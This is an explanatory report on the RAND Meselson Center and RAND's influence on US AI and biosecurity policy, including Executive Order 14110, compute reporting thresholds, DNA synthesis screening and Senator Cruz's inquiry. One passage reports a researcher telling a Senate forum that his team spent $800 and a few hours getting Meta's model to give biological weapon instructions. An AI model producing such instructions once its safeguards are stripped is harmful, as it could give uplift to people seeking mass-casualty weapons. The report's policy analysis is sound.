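# The RAND Meselson Center's influence on US AI and biosecurity policy

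## The Meselson Center and its place within RAND

The Meselson Center was a research centre on biological threats and emerging technologies at RAND, a large American nonprofit research organisation. RAND merged it into a new centre on AI and security on 1 October 2025. By then, the possibility that AI could help someone make a biological weapon was no longer just a specialist worry but a matter of federal policy, and people at RAND had pressed the government on the subject for several years.

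In 2023, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, and several RAND researchers urged the government to track the most powerful AI models and tighten checks on sales of synthetic DNA. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which addressed both matters and told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to report on how AI might help people make weapons of mass destruction. RAND's proposals and the government's actions are both on the public record, but a link between them is much harder to establish.

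The name "RAND" adds to the difficulty because people use it for RAND's president testifying before Congress, the Meselson Center, a sister centre that worked on AI, and a research arm that works under contract to DHS. These had different staff, funding and access to officials.

### RAND and its federal centres

RAND dates from the years after the Second World War. It had nearly 2,000 employees a year into Matheny's tenure as chief executive, according to his ChinaTalk interview, *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future*. RAND's *How We're Funded* puts its revenue for fiscal year 2025 at $469.7 million, excluding subcontracts and RAND-initiated research. Federal agencies supplied about $334 million of that, or 71 per cent, and foundations and other contributors gave $91.4 million.

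The two funding sources pay for different kinds of work. A client that commissions a study chooses the question and has some reason to read the answer. Gifts let RAND choose its own questions, including ones it considers too big, too complex or too new for its clients. Gift-funded research can begin before the government asks for it, but no official is waiting for the results, so the researchers have to find their own readers.

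Some of the commissioned work goes through federally funded research and development centres, which federal agencies sponsor to provide long-term help with studies, analysis and engineering. RAND operates three for the defence department and one for DHS, the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center. DHS chose RAND to run that centre in 2016, and RAND (2016) said its work was expected to include studies of homeland security threats and regulatory policy. The centre also helps DHS answer congressional inquiries, according to its annual report for fiscal 2023.

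The DHS centre belongs to RAND's Homeland Security Research Division, as RAND's *About the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center* explains, whereas the Meselson Center sat in a separate division, Global and Emerging Risks. So when DHS pays, consults or cites RAND, the Meselson Center may not have been involved. This distinction matters because DHS accounted for a large sum, $58.3 million, of RAND's revenue in fiscal 2025. The DHS offices that commissioned work included the one for countering weapons of mass destruction.

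### The Meselson Center

The Meselson Center is part of Global and Emerging Risks, the RAND division for very large dangers, including advanced AI, biotechnology and climate change. RAND calls the centre one of the division's two "inaugural centers", which makes it about as old as the division's research programme. Work that the centre published in 2024 or later came too late to shape an order signed in October 2023, and can only have affected later policy or how agencies carried out the order.

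The centre took its name from Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist born in 1930. Scientists know him for the experiment with Franklin Stahl that showed how DNA copies itself. He also worked in arms control, and his department, Harvard MCB, wrote in *Meselson Wins Lasker Award* that he prompted the United States to drop its biological and chemical weapons programmes. President Nixon announced the end of the offensive biological programme in November 1969 and stopped military research on toxins some months later. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* attributes the toxin decision to Meselson alone.

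Meselson's name suits a centre that wanted to change government decisions, and his case also shows why stories about advisers' influence need caution. Nixon had other reasons to act in 1969, including public opposition to the Vietnam War, so even in this celebrated case the adviser's share in the decision is open to argument.

Sella Nevo directed the centre. He came to RAND from Google, where he led a team that used machine learning to forecast floods. He specialised in information security, particularly protecting model weights (the numbers that encode what an AI model has learned). His background partly explains why a centre named after a biological weapons expert also worked on AI. *Associate Director, Meselson Center (MC), Global and Emerging Risks (GER)*, a RAND job advert from September 2024, describes the centre as concerned with risks that could affect hundreds of millions of people,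 with an emphasis on "biosecurity and AI security".

In the same advert, RAND said the centre pursued "clear and robust theories of change affecting key decisions taken by policymakers". A theory of change is an explicit account of how work will lead to a result, so RAND was asking its researchers to choose projects with a route to a decision in mind. RAND also put the centre's size at $20 million and predicted that it would double within a year or two.

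RAND's *Biosecurity Research Resident* (2025), another advert, offered three-year posts to people who would shape recommendations for the White House, regulators and the intelligence agencies. Possible projects included the risks of AI tools for biology and the security of the biotechnology supply chain. RAND cited a report on screening synthetic DNA orders as an example of its output. Adverts like these show what the centre was trying to do but are poor evidence that it succeeded.

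Some of the centre's work may never have become public. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), written by researchers there, sets out a procedure for deciding whether to publish findings that could help an attacker. A research team answers a short set of questions before a project starts and a fuller set within eight weeks of the start, then repeats both at the end. The team scores the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales, and the two scores place the project in one of four risk categories. Low-risk work proceeds without restriction. For riskier work, the researchers may have to withhold methods or data, and in rare cases stop the project. A centre that follows this procedure could well tell officials things it would not publish, which a comparison of published texts would miss.

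The centre paid for at least some of its research out of gifts and RAND's operating income, including a project on how respirators, air cleaning and early detection could protect essential workers in a catastrophic pandemic. The best-documented gift for biosecurity at RAND is $14 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, which let Matheny decide how to spend it. He designated the money for biosecurity research at RAND and for training new specialists. Open Philanthropy did not mention the Meselson Center, so the centre's share is uncertain, though it was the obvious place for such work. RAND lists the investor Jaan Tallinn and the charity Founders Pledge among the other supporters of the whole division.

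### The sister centre and the merger

The division's other original centre was the Technology and Security Policy Center, or TASP. It studied how AI, biotechnology and other technologies with both civilian and military uses change the competition between states. On the recommendation of its AI governance staff, Open Philanthropy made a separate gift of $6 million, which Matheny allocated to TASP.

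The work of TASP and the Meselson Center overlapped in both AI and biology. The Meselson Center worked on AI security, while TASP had a team testing what AI models could do, and in June 2025 RAND was looking for someone to run that team's work on biological risk. A RAND test of whether a chatbot could assist a biological attack is therefore not necessarily Meselson Center research, even if it fits the centre's mission.

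On 1 October 2025, RAND merged the two into the RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology (RAND CAST), saying that this would join policy analysis with technical expertise. RAND's *Staff* lists Nevo as the founding director, with Henry Willis in charge of biological risk and resilience and Steph Guerra in charge of "AIxBio", RAND's label for the overlap of AI and biotechnology. CAST remains in the Global and Emerging Risks division, which Matan Chorev has led since March 2026, according to RAND's *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director* (2026).

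CAST took over the biological work of both predecessors. It studies how to detect and contain outbreaks, as well as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules. It also runs a testing programme called Canary with METR, a group that evaluates AI models. In a July 2026 RAND interview, *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era*, Nevo recalled that models "couldn't really do much" when the evaluations began three years earlier. He said they could now work with remotely operated laboratories to design and make various potentially concerning products with no human involved, and were getting closer to synthesising pathogens on their own.

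The centre has also continued to publish policy proposals. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo et al., 2026), published in May 2026, contains the proceedings of a workshop that RAND held with the organisation Helena. In August, RAND proposed nine safeguards, ranging from managing access to dangerous information to deterring would-be attackers. Their lead author, Guerra, told Axios that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed" (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026).

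### What the worry is

The policies at issue cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Biology gets most of the attention, and it raises concern for two separate reasons.

One involves language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. They might explain, plan and troubleshoot well enough to let a person without specialist training work with a known disease agent. The RAND study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) started from this possibility and stressed that individuals and groups outside government can get the technology.

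The other involves biological design tools, which are programs that work on biological material such as proteins and genomes. They are most useful to people with expertise, and the fear is that they could help such people make agents worse than those in nature. Richard Moulange, of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in Britain, told 80,000 Hours that the concern extends even to what AI could add to the Russian state's abilities. His centre and RAND reviewed more than 1,100 publicly available tools from 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. They placed 13 of the 57 in the highest category of concern, as RAND reported in the newsletter that announced the merger. Many of the riskiest tools were fully open source, so limiting access to chatbots would not keep people from using them.

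Specialists use "uplift" to mean the help an AI model gives an attacker beyond what other sources, such as the internet, already provide. A chatbot that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who has the textbook. Uplift can also mean an increase in the number of capable people. For example, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models a rise of ten percentage points in the share of science and engineering graduates able to synthesise a virus as complex as influenza.

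How much any of this raises the chance of an attack is still disputed, especially for attackers acting alone. The scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that threat assessments should rest on firmer evidence and consider the whole process of developing a weapon (summarised in Pandora Report, 2026). Her argument applies directly to uplift, because a model can greatly help an attacker with one step and still leave them unable to complete the next.

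Compute thresholds and nucleic acid synthesis screening are two policy tools that come up repeatedly. A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training, such as 10^26 arithmetic operations, above which a rule applies to an AI model. Thresholds are attractive because a developer can calculate the figure before anyone has tested the model. But training compute is only a rough guide to danger, and a small model trained on the right biological data could be dangerous while falling well below the threshold. Nucleic acid synthesis screening applies when a design on a computer is turned into physical material. Companies that make DNA and RNA to order check the requested sequence against those of dangerous organisms, and check who the customer is.

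A president can apply such tools by executive order, which directs federal agencies in using the powers and money Congress has already given them. An order stays in force until a president revokes it, a court strikes it down or Congress overrides it. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, just under fifteen months after it was issued.

### Evidence of influence

RAND shaped a policy if the policy would have been different without RAND. Nobody can observe what would have happened in 2023 without RAND, so any judgement has to rest on indirect evidence, of which there are three kinds.

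Comparing RAND's proposals with the texts of federal policy shows how closely the two match, but a match may come from a common source. RAND's researchers and the government's drafters could both draw on the US National Academies' 2004 and 2018 guidance on judging risky biological research, and on the health department's 2010 voluntary screening guidelines for DNA makers. Agreement on an unusual detail is therefore stronger evidence of RAND's influence than agreement on a general aim.

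Insiders' accounts describe the drafting more directly, but each person saw only some of the work, and many have a stake in how it is told. Nevo said in his 2026 interview that CAST "has been pivotal in recent years to U.S. policy", but he was speaking as its director, in a RAND publication, and he named no particular decision that it had changed. People who object to RAND's influence also have a reason to exaggerate it, so critics' accounts do not simply correct for insiders' bias.

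The remaining evidence is the government's use of RAND's research, which shows up mainly in citations. A citation shows that officials knew of a study, but not whether it changed their decision or was added to support one they had already made. In 2025, RAND told job applicants that the White House had used TASP's research, which could mean either.

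## RAND's recommendations compared with federal policy

Between February and September 2023, two people from RAND gave Congress five statements relevant to the order Biden signed that October. Neither represented the Meselson Center. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, gave four of the statements. Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist who had worked at the National Security Council and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), gave the fifth. In a letter for the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz later called Alstott the director of TASP.

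### From two threats to one

Matheny's statement to the House intelligence committee on 28 February, which RAND published as *RAND President and CEO Presenting to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* (2023), addressed "two significant threats to national security", synthetic biology and AI. He said synthetic biology, the redesign of organisms at the genetic level, could let a state, a group or one person build new viruses able to kill many millions, and AI could produce cyber weapons and disinformation on a new scale. All six of his recommendations were for the intelligence agencies, and he proposed no rules for AI developers or DNA makers. The recommendations included collecting more intelligence on foreign companies and giving security clearances to hundreds of leading scientists and engineers.

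Eight days later, Matheny (2023) connected the two threats in his testimony to the Senate homeland security committee, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, adding "the design of advanced biological weapons" to the dangers of AI. He asked for more spending on biosecurity because AI might help people design pathogens far more destructive than natural ones. He also suggested tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes, but the reason he gave was that someone could steal or subvert it.

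Matheny's written testimony then stopped covering biology, and his AI proposals became more specific. On 19 April, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he proposed using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to make companies report large computing clusters, training runs and finished models. He suggested thresholds of 1,000 AI chips, 10^27 "bit operations" and 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). On 22 June, in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he repeated the proposal to the House science committee with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The two computing thresholds may be closer than they look, because one operation handles many bits. At 16 bits per operation, 10^27 bit operations are about 6 × 10^25 operations.

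Matheny was still concerned about biological risks at the June hearing. In answer to a question about open research, he named biological weapons among the possible misuses of the largest models and recommended testing such models before anyone released them openly (House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024).

In *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats on 19 September, Alstott (2023) said that existing models could already assist biological attacks that would cause pandemics, and that better models would keep lowering the barriers until a lone actor could cause one. Gene synthesis machines were also becoming cheaper and more common. Because AI wouldrovide the knowledge for an attack and these machines the material, he asked for controls on both. Four of his six recommendations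 concerned AI and two concerned gene synthesis. In a footnote, he credits Matheny's earlier testimony as the basis for his own.

Alstott said at the hearing that information had been the last barrier to biological weapons (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Advanced Technology*, 2023). Someone who knows how to build a nuclear weapon still has to find fissile material, he argued, whereas human cells are "the factories for a pandemic". RAND was running an experiment to measure how much AI helped, but it was unfinished and he would not discuss interim results.

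Dewey Murdick, a witness who directed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), disagreed about the danger from chatbots. He thought the information barrier was "already extremely low" and that other measures probably deserved higher priority, including DNA sequence screening, which was also one of the main measures Alstott wanted. Support for screening is therefore poor evidence of RAND's influence, since people could favor it without accepting RAND's view of AI.

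Maggie Hassan, the subcommittee's chair, said Congress had given less attention to "so-called catastrophic risks", such as AI helping terrorists with unconventional weapons. Her first question to Alstott drew on a Senate forum the week before, where an AI researcher had said that his team spent $800 and a few hours getting Meta's system to give instructions for a biological weapon.

### The six recommendations beside the order

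A year later, Cruz wrote that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" in Alstott's testimony. As support, he told readers in a footnote to compare the two documents, but he did not match individual provisions to recommendations.

The comparison depends on the term "dual-use foundation model," which section 3(k) of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) defines as a broadly trained model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious security risk. One example in the definition is "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to make or use CBRN weapons. Section 4.2 sets reporting duties for developers of such models, and section 4.4 covers CBRN threats and synthetic DNA.

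| Alstott's recommendation | Closest words in the order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Owners of large clusters (for example, over 10,000 advanced chips) report them, secure them and check customers running very large computations | 4.2(a)(ii): report "the existence and location of these clusters"; 4.2(c): cloud companies report "when a foreign person transacts" with them to train a large model | Reporting adopted; customer checks weakened to cover foreigners only; duty to secure clusters omitted |
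| Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations keep them secure against theft and leaks | 4.2(a)(i): report "the physical and cybersecurity measures taken to protect those model weights" | Weakened: a duty to report security, with no required standard |
| Independent assessors examine these models, and unsafe ones can be held back | 4.2(a)(i): report "performance in relevant AI red-team testing"; 3(k) defines the models | Weakened to companies' reports of test results; power to hold models back omitted |
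| A safe harbour lets companies and government share safety problems | None in 3(k), 4.2 or 4.4; the nearest is the duty in 4.2(a)(i) to provide "information, reports, or records" | Omitted |
| Sellers of gene synthesis services and devices check their customers | 4.4(b)(i): "customer screening approaches to support due diligence" | Weakened to a condition of federal research funding |
| Makers screen genetic material over a set length (for example, 50 base pairs) for danger | 4.4(b)(i): "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable synthetic nucleic acid procurement screening mechanisms" | Weakened to a condition of federal research funding; length omitted |

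Cruz's claim is therefore wrong as stated. The order addressed the subjects of five recommendations but adopted none of them in full. It left out the safe harbour, which would protect companies that disclose problems; section 4.2 only requires them to disclose.

The largest gap is in the power to block unsafe models. Alstott compared his proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, in which the agency can stop a launch. Under section 4.2 of the order, a company tested its model and sent the results to the government, but the section gave officials no power to block the model's release. Until official testing guidance existed, the results had to include any tests of whether the model made biological weapons easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use, which was the danger that worried Alstott.

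Part of the explanation is probably legal. Alstott was speaking to legislators, who can create a licensing system, while Biden was limited to existing powers, which allowed him to demand information from companies and attach conditions to research grants. A weaker provision in the order therefore does not show that the drafters rejected RAND's argument.

The order's cluster threshold, a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, was also much higher than Alstott's. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs roughly 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. At lower precision it would need fewer, but still well over 10,000.

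Cruz would have found a closer match to Section 4.2 in Matheny's testimony than in Alstott's. In April, Matheny named the Defense Production Act as the legal basis for requiring companies to report clusters, training runs and models, and in June he proposed a threshold of 10^26 operations for training runs. Section 4.2 rests on the same Act, covers the same three subjects and uses the same figure. Alstott didn't mention the Act in his written statement, and he applied the 10^26 figure to security.

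Such a specific match is evidence of RAND's influence, but not proof. Alstott described 10^26 as several times more computation than anyone had used before, so other people looking for a round number just above existing models could also have chosen it. Matheny and Alstott had both worked at OSTP and the National Security Council, and may have brought ideas from the White House to RAND as well as from RAND to the White House. But Cruz's letter cites Politico's report that RAND staff supplied written drafts, which, if accurate, would make direct influence more likely.

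### What the order added

The order also contains biological provisions that appear in none of the five statements. Developers had to report models trained primarily on biological sequence data once training used more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the general threshold. The lower threshold covers biological models that the general one would miss. Hopkins's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* reports that Evo 2, released in February 2025, used 2.25 × 10^24 operations, more than twenty times the biological threshold and less than a fortieth of the general one. Matheny and Alstott had suggested only general thresholds, so this provision probably came from someone else or from discussions outside the hearings.

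Section 4.4 required the defence department to commission a National Academies study of how AI could increase or reduce biosecurity risks, and of the dangers of training AI on the government's biological data. Another section required agencies to review federal data that might help people make CBRN weapons. RAND's witnesses had not mentioned government datasets.

Matheny and Alstott did not ask for the DHS report either. The order directed DHS to assess which types of AI model might present CBRN risks and recommend how to regulate them. Matheny had asked for intelligence assessments of AI and synthetic biology in February. Alstott told Hassan that the first step was to characterise the threats "at a technical level". Both remarks are compatible with such a report.

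### Earlier proposals for DNA screening

Others recommended screening synthetic DNA long before RAND did. In its analysis of section 4.4, CSET found that biosecurity experts, including the government's National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, had recommended mandatory checks on sequences and customers for decades. The health department updated its 2010 screening guidelines in 2023. Most commercial suppliers had already committed to screening through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group.

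In July 2023, two months before Alstott testified, Senator Ed Markey and Representative Anna Eshoo introduced the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, which would have required suppliers to screen orders.

Even details that look distinctive to RAND may have come from elsewhere. Alstott wanted the rules to include benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA, and the health department's 2023 update also recommended this. The order directed OSTP to build on existing federal guidance. RAND may have helped get screening into an order about AI, where CSET thought readers might be surprised to find it, but the content of the policy was already available.

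The order's main change was to have agencies that funded life-science research require grantees to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed the new screening framework. CSET expected this requirement to cover most biological research, but pointed out that it would not affect a lone attacker without a federal grant. Alstott's testimony had focused on that kind of attacker.

### Screening policy from 2024 to 2026

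Under the framework OSTP published in April 2024, suppliers were to screen sequences of 200 nucleotides or more at first, and of 50 or more from October 2026. (A nucleotide is one unit of a DNA strand, and a base pair is two matched units, so the lengths are comparable.) Federal policy thus included Alstott's example of 50 base pairs, but with a delay of more than two years. Screening short sequences matters because a buyer can order a dangerous sequence in pieces and assemble it, but short pieces are harder to screen because they carry less information about the organism they came from.

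Screening software has since become able to detect fragments of the shorter length. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz 2026) tested four screening programs on fragments encoding AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides without further modification, and upgrades improved the other two.

In *Public Comment*, a submission for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organisation, Carter and Teran traced the framework to section 4.4 of the order and said it built on the industry's voluntary commitments and the guidance of 2010 and 2023. They did not name RAND. If RAND shaped section 4.4, it influenced the framework indirectly, but Carter and Teran attributed the framework mostly to older work.

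President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reporting rules for AI models. In May 2025 he signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research, which renewed the requirement that research funding depend on DNA screening and called for a revised framework. Hopkins, who works at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave the deadline as 1 August 2025.

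The administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan went further by calling for mechanisms to enforce screening instead of relying on suppliers' assurances. It also proposed that suppliers share data to identify malicious customers, which could help catch someone who splits an order between companies. This resembles the universal, continuously updated screening mechanism that Alstott wanted. But Hopkins wrote that both measures had been among her centre's main recommendations, so RAND was at most one of several groups asking for them.

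The new screening policy appeared on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the August 2025 deadline. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*, describes its terms. Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from government-approved suppliers. The suppliers must verify customers and screen orders of 50 base pairs or more. The rules take effect in stages over 340 days.

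On paper this is close to what Alstott requested in 2023, apart from the limit to federally funded researchers. The experts whom *Science* interviewed welcomed it with reservations:

- Kevin Esvelt of MIT warned that an attacker could still buy many shorter fragments from different suppliers.
- Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy applies only to new benchtop machines, leaving many existing ones in use, and that people can modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch.
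- Drew Endy of Stanford doubted that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has to put the policy into effect, would have enough money.

Other biosecurity groups were still pressing for wider coverage. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out goals for Sentinel Bio, which funds such work. One is for more than 80 per cent of companies selling synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030.

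The policy closest to RAND's testimony was compute reporting, which the executive order described in nearly the same words as Matheny. It ended when the order was revoked. DNA screening lasted through a change of president, but it had so many earlier advocates that its survival is weak evidence of RAND's influence.

### Powerful models and Congress

Trump returned to the oversight of powerful models in June 2026 with *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their cyber capabilities. The order does not mention biological weapons, and section 3(c) states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing of new models. Early government access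 somewhat resembles the independent assessment Alstott recommended, but the arrangement is voluntary and does not cover biology, so there is little reason to trace it to his testimony.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared the two orders and described a shift from AI safety towards security against threats such as cyberattacks. It also reported that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. Alstott had wanted the government to be able to hold back a model, and in this case it did, but outside the voluntary arrangement and because of a different danger. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (August 2026), senators asked the administration what standards and legal authority it would use for such restrictions.

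Congress could settle the matter by statute. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) lists legislative proposals on biosecurity and AI over about fifteen pages. In December 2024, Hassan and Mitt Romney, the two senators who led the subcommittee that held Alstott's hearing, joined three colleagues in introducing one of these proposals, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have created a federal office to review the most powerful models for biological and other extreme risks, with the power to stop their release. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. Both senators had heard RAND's case directly, but they had also heard from other witnesses and from technology executives.

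Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in early 2026 to make DNA screening a general legal duty for suppliers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, found support for such a duty in both parties and in the industry, but listed congressional gridlock among the obstacles. The November policy did not create a general duty. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urged Congress to extend screening beyond federally funded science and noted that the legislative text already existed.

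## Who drafted the order: staff, funding and the Senate inquiry

By the time Biden signed Executive Order 14110, Matheny and Alstott had both moved from White House jobs to RAND. Unlike most outside experts, they knew how the White House made technology policy and knew some of the people making it. Critics said that RAND's money came partly from an investor in Anthropic, one of the companies the order would affect.

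### From the White House to RAND

Matheny spent much of his earlier career in intelligence research. He directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which develops technology for US intelligence agencies, and then founded CSET at Georgetown, according to the *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) that accompanied his June 2023 testimony. Congress appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018.

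He worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. ARLIS, a security research laboratory at the University of Maryland, lists three posts for him there, all dealing with technology or national security: deputy assistant to the president, a deputy director of OSTP and a coordinator at the National Security Council. He took over at RAND on 5 July 2022, as RAND (2022) had announced a month earlier. This was before ChatGPT's release and almost sixteen months before the order, so he did not work on the order as an official. Alstott took a similar route, from IARPA to the White House and then to RAND.

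Matheny hired Ben Buchanan, who had run a project on AI and cybersecurity at CSET, to help with AI policy at the White House. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) shows this using records released under the Freedom of Information Act. Buchanan stayed after Matheny left, and by 2023 he was the White House's special adviser on AI.

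Matheny hired Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets federal agencies borrow specialists from universities and think tanks. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it every month. CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of its funding, but because of the reimbursement, that money did not ultimately pay for Buchanan's time in government.

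Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had strictly followed the law and ethics requirements and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner also asked RAND for a comment from Matheny but reported none.

The documents show that Matheny brought Buchanan into government, but not that Buchanan gave RAND special treatment a year or more later. The Examiner's reporters linked Buchanan most closely to the restriction of chip exports to China, which Anthropic supported, and they did not describe his work on Executive Order 14110. Matheny once quoted the line "personnel is policy" to ChinaTalk, but he was talking about hiring at RAND.

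### Accounts of the drafting

The most detailed claims about RAND's part in the order come from Politico's December 2023 reporting, which Cruz used in his 13 September 2024 letter to Matheny for the Senate Commerce Committee. Cruz wrote that Matheny had "openly admitted", days before Biden signed the order, that RAND had helped the White House draft it. He also cited Politico's report that RAND's "senior information scientist" (Alstott's title) and other RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which covers AI safety and security.

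According to Cruz, a RAND spokesperson said after the order came out that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz considered this an attempt to play down RAND's work on the order.

The two versions are closer than Cruz suggested. People who have worked in the White House know that officials can more easily use a recommendation that reads like an order, so "initial recommendations" and "written drafts" could describe the same documents. RAND and its critics agree that its staff contributed but disagree about how much. Cruz said the drafts came from Alstott and unnamed colleagues, and said of Matheny only that he had acknowledged RAND's help.

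Even if RAND wrote a long draft, little of it might have survived in the final text, because the agencies that will carry out an order usually comment on it and Justice Department lawyers review it before the president signs. Biden's AI staff may also have disagreed with one another. Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team* expresses doubt that everyone writing his AI policy agreed on making American leadership a priority. Without the drafts, the best clue to what survived is the order's wording, which matches Matheny's testimony most closely in the rules on reporting large models.

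Cruz asked for records that could have settled much of this. He wanted a detailed explanation of RAND's role and the names of everyone at RAND who had worked on the order or advised the government about it. He also asked for a list of RAND's meetings with federal employees between 1 June and 1 November 2023 and the documents RAND had given the government since January 2021, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role*. He set a deadline of 27 September 2024.

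RAND does not appear to have published a reply. Cruz was then the senior Republican on a committee that Democrats controlled, so he could ask for the records but not subpoena them on his own. He became chairman in January 2025, the month Trump revoked the order.

More than a year before the letter, Matheny had told ChinaTalk that RAND occasionally got "some angry letters" about its analysis and kept working. He thought RAND had kept its credibility with both parties partly because most of its questions came from career civil servants, who stay when administrations change. That is a reasonable defence of most of RAND's government work, but it applies less well to the order, because an executive order is a president's own policy and political appointees have a lot of influence over it.

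### The conflict-of-interest argument

Cruz argued that RAND had close ties to AI companies that stood to gain from the order. The fullest version of the argument is that an investor in Anthropic funded RAND, RAND's president helped oversee Anthropic, and RAND then wrote rules that suited the company. Most of these ties are well documented, but the motive is inferred.

The money came through Open Philanthropy. Cruz put its 2023 grants to RAND for work on AI risk at $16 million. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* describes the larger of the two, $10.5 million in October, which leaves about $5.5 million for the other, in April. Later grants included $2.5 million in May 2025, listed in *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* by Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

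| Date of gift | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | About $5.5 million | Fellowships and research on emerging technology |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Technology policy training, RAND's graduate school, a China research centre and a fund for policy research |
| 2024 | $2.5 million | Technology policy training and the research fund |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | TASP |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four purposes as in October 2023 |

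Only the April 2023 gift came early enough to pay for much work on the order. Open Philanthropy made the next gift in the month Biden signed the order, but the timing is weak evidence that the two were connected.

The $16 million was less than 5 per cent of RAND's annual revenue, but it mattered disproportionately because Matheny could spend it as he chose. He told ChinaTalk that RAND had at least as much unconstrained money as in its early years, and credited foundations for much of this. RAND was then recruiting for a technology policy fellowship, probably the training programme in the table. Fellows decided how to use about 80 per cent of their time and spent the rest on analysis for policymakers, which could put them in contact with assistant secretaries of defence and state.

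RAND usually answers worries about funders by saying that they do not control its findings. Matheny said of government clients in the same interview that a sponsor owns the question, but "We own the results." Open Philanthropy did not commission particular findings with these gifts. Its *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)* explains that Matheny's work at IARPA, CSET and the White House had impressed the foundation.

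This supports another reply, which the Washington Examiner included in its own article, that donors often support people who already agree with them. Matheny seems to have held his views sincerely. Asked in *RAND's Matheny on AI, X-Risk, & Bureaucracy* (Schneider and Hauser, 2023) what he would study with a year and a research team of his own, he chose guardrails for AI and synthetic biology comparable to those on nuclear technology. But a donor who funds only sincere people still helps decide which views reach officials. The reply answers the charge that Open Philanthropy told RAND what to say, but not whether its money gave one set of concerns an advantage.

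That question has since become part of a political fight over effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and has put much of its money into preventing catastrophes. The writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt told Fortune (2025) that a small circle of the movement's donors had spent more than $1 billion on extreme risks from AI, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest donor. Open Philanthropy denied that it was spreading doom and said it believed technology had greatly improved human well-being. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the Trump administration was also attacking the movement, while critics called the attacks a distraction from the public's growing worry about AI.

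Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. The Washington Examiner reported that his stake had reached about $500 million by 2025, when he moved it to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. Cruz overstated the connection when he called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI, because its money came mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna.

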